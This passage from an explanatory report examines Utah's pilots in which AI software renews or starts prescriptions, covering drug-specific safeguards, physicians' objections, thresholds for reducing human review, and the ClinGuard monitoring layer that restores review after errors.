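Option A may also exclude fewer people than the office implies, because someone without a primary care provider could still get a renewal by accepting the free video visit. The rule would exclude only people who would not or could not take the visit, and the office does not estimate how many there are.

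The argument that option A adds little safety depends partly on two safeguards. The first is that a physician reviews every renewal, but this happens only in phase one. The second is the drug list, which the office describes as excluding drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the list includes metformin, a diabetes drug that the memorandum itself uses as an example of a drug for which kidney tests matter. It would make sense to use option B in phase one and to reconsider option A for such drugs before the software starts renewing them on its own.

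### Changes drug by drug

Members of Utah's medical and pharmacy boards had raised concerns about particular drugs, and the office responded with separate proposals for each.

| Drug | Main concern | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|
| Flecainide and similar heart-rhythm drugs | Risks of the drugs themselves | Remove from the list |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel | Bleeding | Ask about bleeding, signs of a stroke, new painkillers and planned procedures, and send any "yes" to a physician. Require current laboratory results, a physician visit at about 90 days and a review twice a year after that |
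| Prednisone and methylprednisolone | Harm from long or repeated use | Never renew short courses automatically. For long-term prednisone, require a physician visit at 60 days and every three months after that |
| Chlorthalidone, a diuretic | Disturbed blood salts | Require a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a physician visit at 90 days |

These proposals split one decision, "renew or escalate", into several with different safeguards, as a hospital would split a row in its register. For blood thinners, a fixed list of questions determines when to escalate, so testers can check whether every "yes" reaches a physician. This safeguard still depends on patients recognizing and reporting their symptoms.

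The FAQ confirms that the state has removed flecainide, along with butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills.

The office also wanted changes to Doctronic's terms of service, which said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. A company that does not pay for the harm its errors cause has less reason to prevent them, so the office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot.

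### The physicians' objections

In an April 20 letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The members wrote that they had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They argued that each refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, and that patients who keep refilling drugs without assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

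State officials refused the next day. They said that several medical professionals had vetted the pilot, that physicians were reviewing every renewal, and that patients must still see a physician at regular intervals. This was a fair answer about phase one, when the software could not issue anything alone, but it did less to address the board's main worry about what would happen once the software could. The state has since set up a working group with the board.

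The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, addressed the later phases in June. It argued that agreement rates alone do not show that the software is safe to use on its own. It opposed any move to autonomous renewals without independently validated evidence of safety, including evidence on whether the software misses important problems, wrongly refuses refills or works less well for underserved groups.

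The state could collect much of the evidence about autonomous renewals before allowing any. In phase one, it could have outside physicians judge the same requests from full records while Doctronic's physicians continue to approve each renewal. Outside evaluators are also preferable because physicians have a professional interest in keeping this work and state officials have a stake in a program they created.

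### A new prescription for acne

On October 5, 2026, Utah approved a pilot, run by the company Nolla Health, in which AI issues first prescriptions. The software assesses a patient's acne and prescribes from a short list of creams and gels. It may not prescribe pills, and it must block or escalate anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne.

Starting a treatment is usually a bigger decision than continuing one, because the software has to diagnose the patient. But the stakes here are lower than for many of Doctronic's renewals. A wrong cream usually causes irritation that stops when the patient stops using it, while a wrongly renewed blood thinner can kill. The AI office says that, as a general rule, it is less willing to test a use when a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo.

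Review also loosens in three stages here. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, then reviews decisions afterward up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The FAQ describes a stricter first stage, in which two independent physicians approve each prescription, and a final sample of at least 10% each month.

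Utah's pilot with the company Legion Health, which renews psychiatric prescriptions, is a useful comparison because its conditions for advancing are numerical. The Utah Department of Commerce lists them in its summary of the agreement.

| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the software may do | Renew about 190 drugs | Renew certain psychiatric drugs | Start creams and gels for acne |
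| Review before issue | 250 prescriptions in each drug group | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Review after issue | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Up to the 500th patient |
| Later sample | 5% to 10% a month | Monthly | At least 10% a month |
| Agreement needed to advance | No figure in the agreement | Over 98%, then over 99% | At least 95%, with no missed exclusions |

Doctronic's 91% agreement with the first physician would have failed both Legion's test and Nolla's. Reviewers who approve everything can also produce a high agreement rate, so a hospital that sets an agreement threshold should plant errors to check that its reviewers are paying attention.

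Nolla's requirement of no missed exclusions is good because it targets the worst errors. How much meeting it proves depends on how many patients should have triggered an exclusion. If only five of the first 100 should have, and the software stopped all five, it could still be missing up to 45% of such patients. The state also has outside auditors stress-test the guardrails, and those tests can supply many more of these cases.

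The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from disclaiming liability for harm in its terms of service. The state seems to have learned from the problem with Doctronic's terms.

### When to tighten review again

A plan for loosening review also needs rules for restoring it. For Nolla, a critical system failure, a data breach or a severe adverse event pauses the software's independent prescribing and returns every case to physician review. The company must report the event within 24 hours. Under Doctronic's agreement, if the company breaks its obligations, the state can ask for a plan to fix the problem and cancel the agreement if the plan is inadequate, but no particular event automatically restores full review.

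*ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) proposes building the return to human review into software. A separate layer checks each action an agent proposes and controls how much the agent may do alone. At level 0 the agent only drafts, at level 1 a person approves each action, and at level 2 the agent acts alone on defined, low-risk administrative tasks. A "circuit breaker" lowers the level and sends the remaining work to people after near misses, long delays, worse results for one group of patients or unusual patterns of approval. An approval rate of 100% can also set off an alarm, since it may mean the checks have stopped working.

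ClinGuard uses a running total, called a CUSUM, to detect a gradual decline. A hospital could keep a simple version by hand. It would subtract 0.04 from the total for each case reviewed and add 1 for each error found, never letting the total fall below zero. If reviewers find errors in 2% of cases, the total keeps returning to zero. If they find errors in 6%, the total rises by about 2 for every 100 cases. The hospital would restore full review when the total reached a limit set in advance, such as 3.

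ClinGuard has not yet run in live care. Wu and colleagues planted faults, such as an invented policy number or outdated patient information, in 1,500 proposed actions. The expected check caught 91% of them in synthetic records and 87% in real hospital records. But no proposal in these tests reached approval, partly because the records lacked required forms, so the tests can't show whether the system would let sound proposals through. Changing the autonomy level took less than a thousandth of a second, so in practice nearly all the delay would come from noticing the problem.

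A hospital also needs enough physicians to resume full review. Suppose an agent handles 300 renewals a day and a physician spends three minutes on each review. A 10% sample takes an hour and a half, while full review takes 15 hours. Without extra physicians, restoring full review would leave patients waiting for drugs they need, so the plan should include a stopgap. In Utah, a pharmacist can often give a 30-day emergency refill of a drug that is not a controlled substance.

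Stopping the agent doesn't help patients it has already handled. If an alarm on June 20 turns out to involve an update from June 1, someone should review the unread renewals from those 20 days, starting with the most dangerous drugs.

Full review can resume automatically, but the person who owns that row of the register should decide whether to loosen it again, based on new cases. The same applies after a model change, even if nothing has gone wrong. Doctronic proposes using clinical outcomes to train its AI, yet it counts the patients or prescriptions in each phase regardless of which version of the software handled them. Wu and colleagues would require tests on stored cases and a new performance baseline whenever the model changes. A hospital could also require a person to approve each of the new version's decisions until it has passed the same test as the old one.
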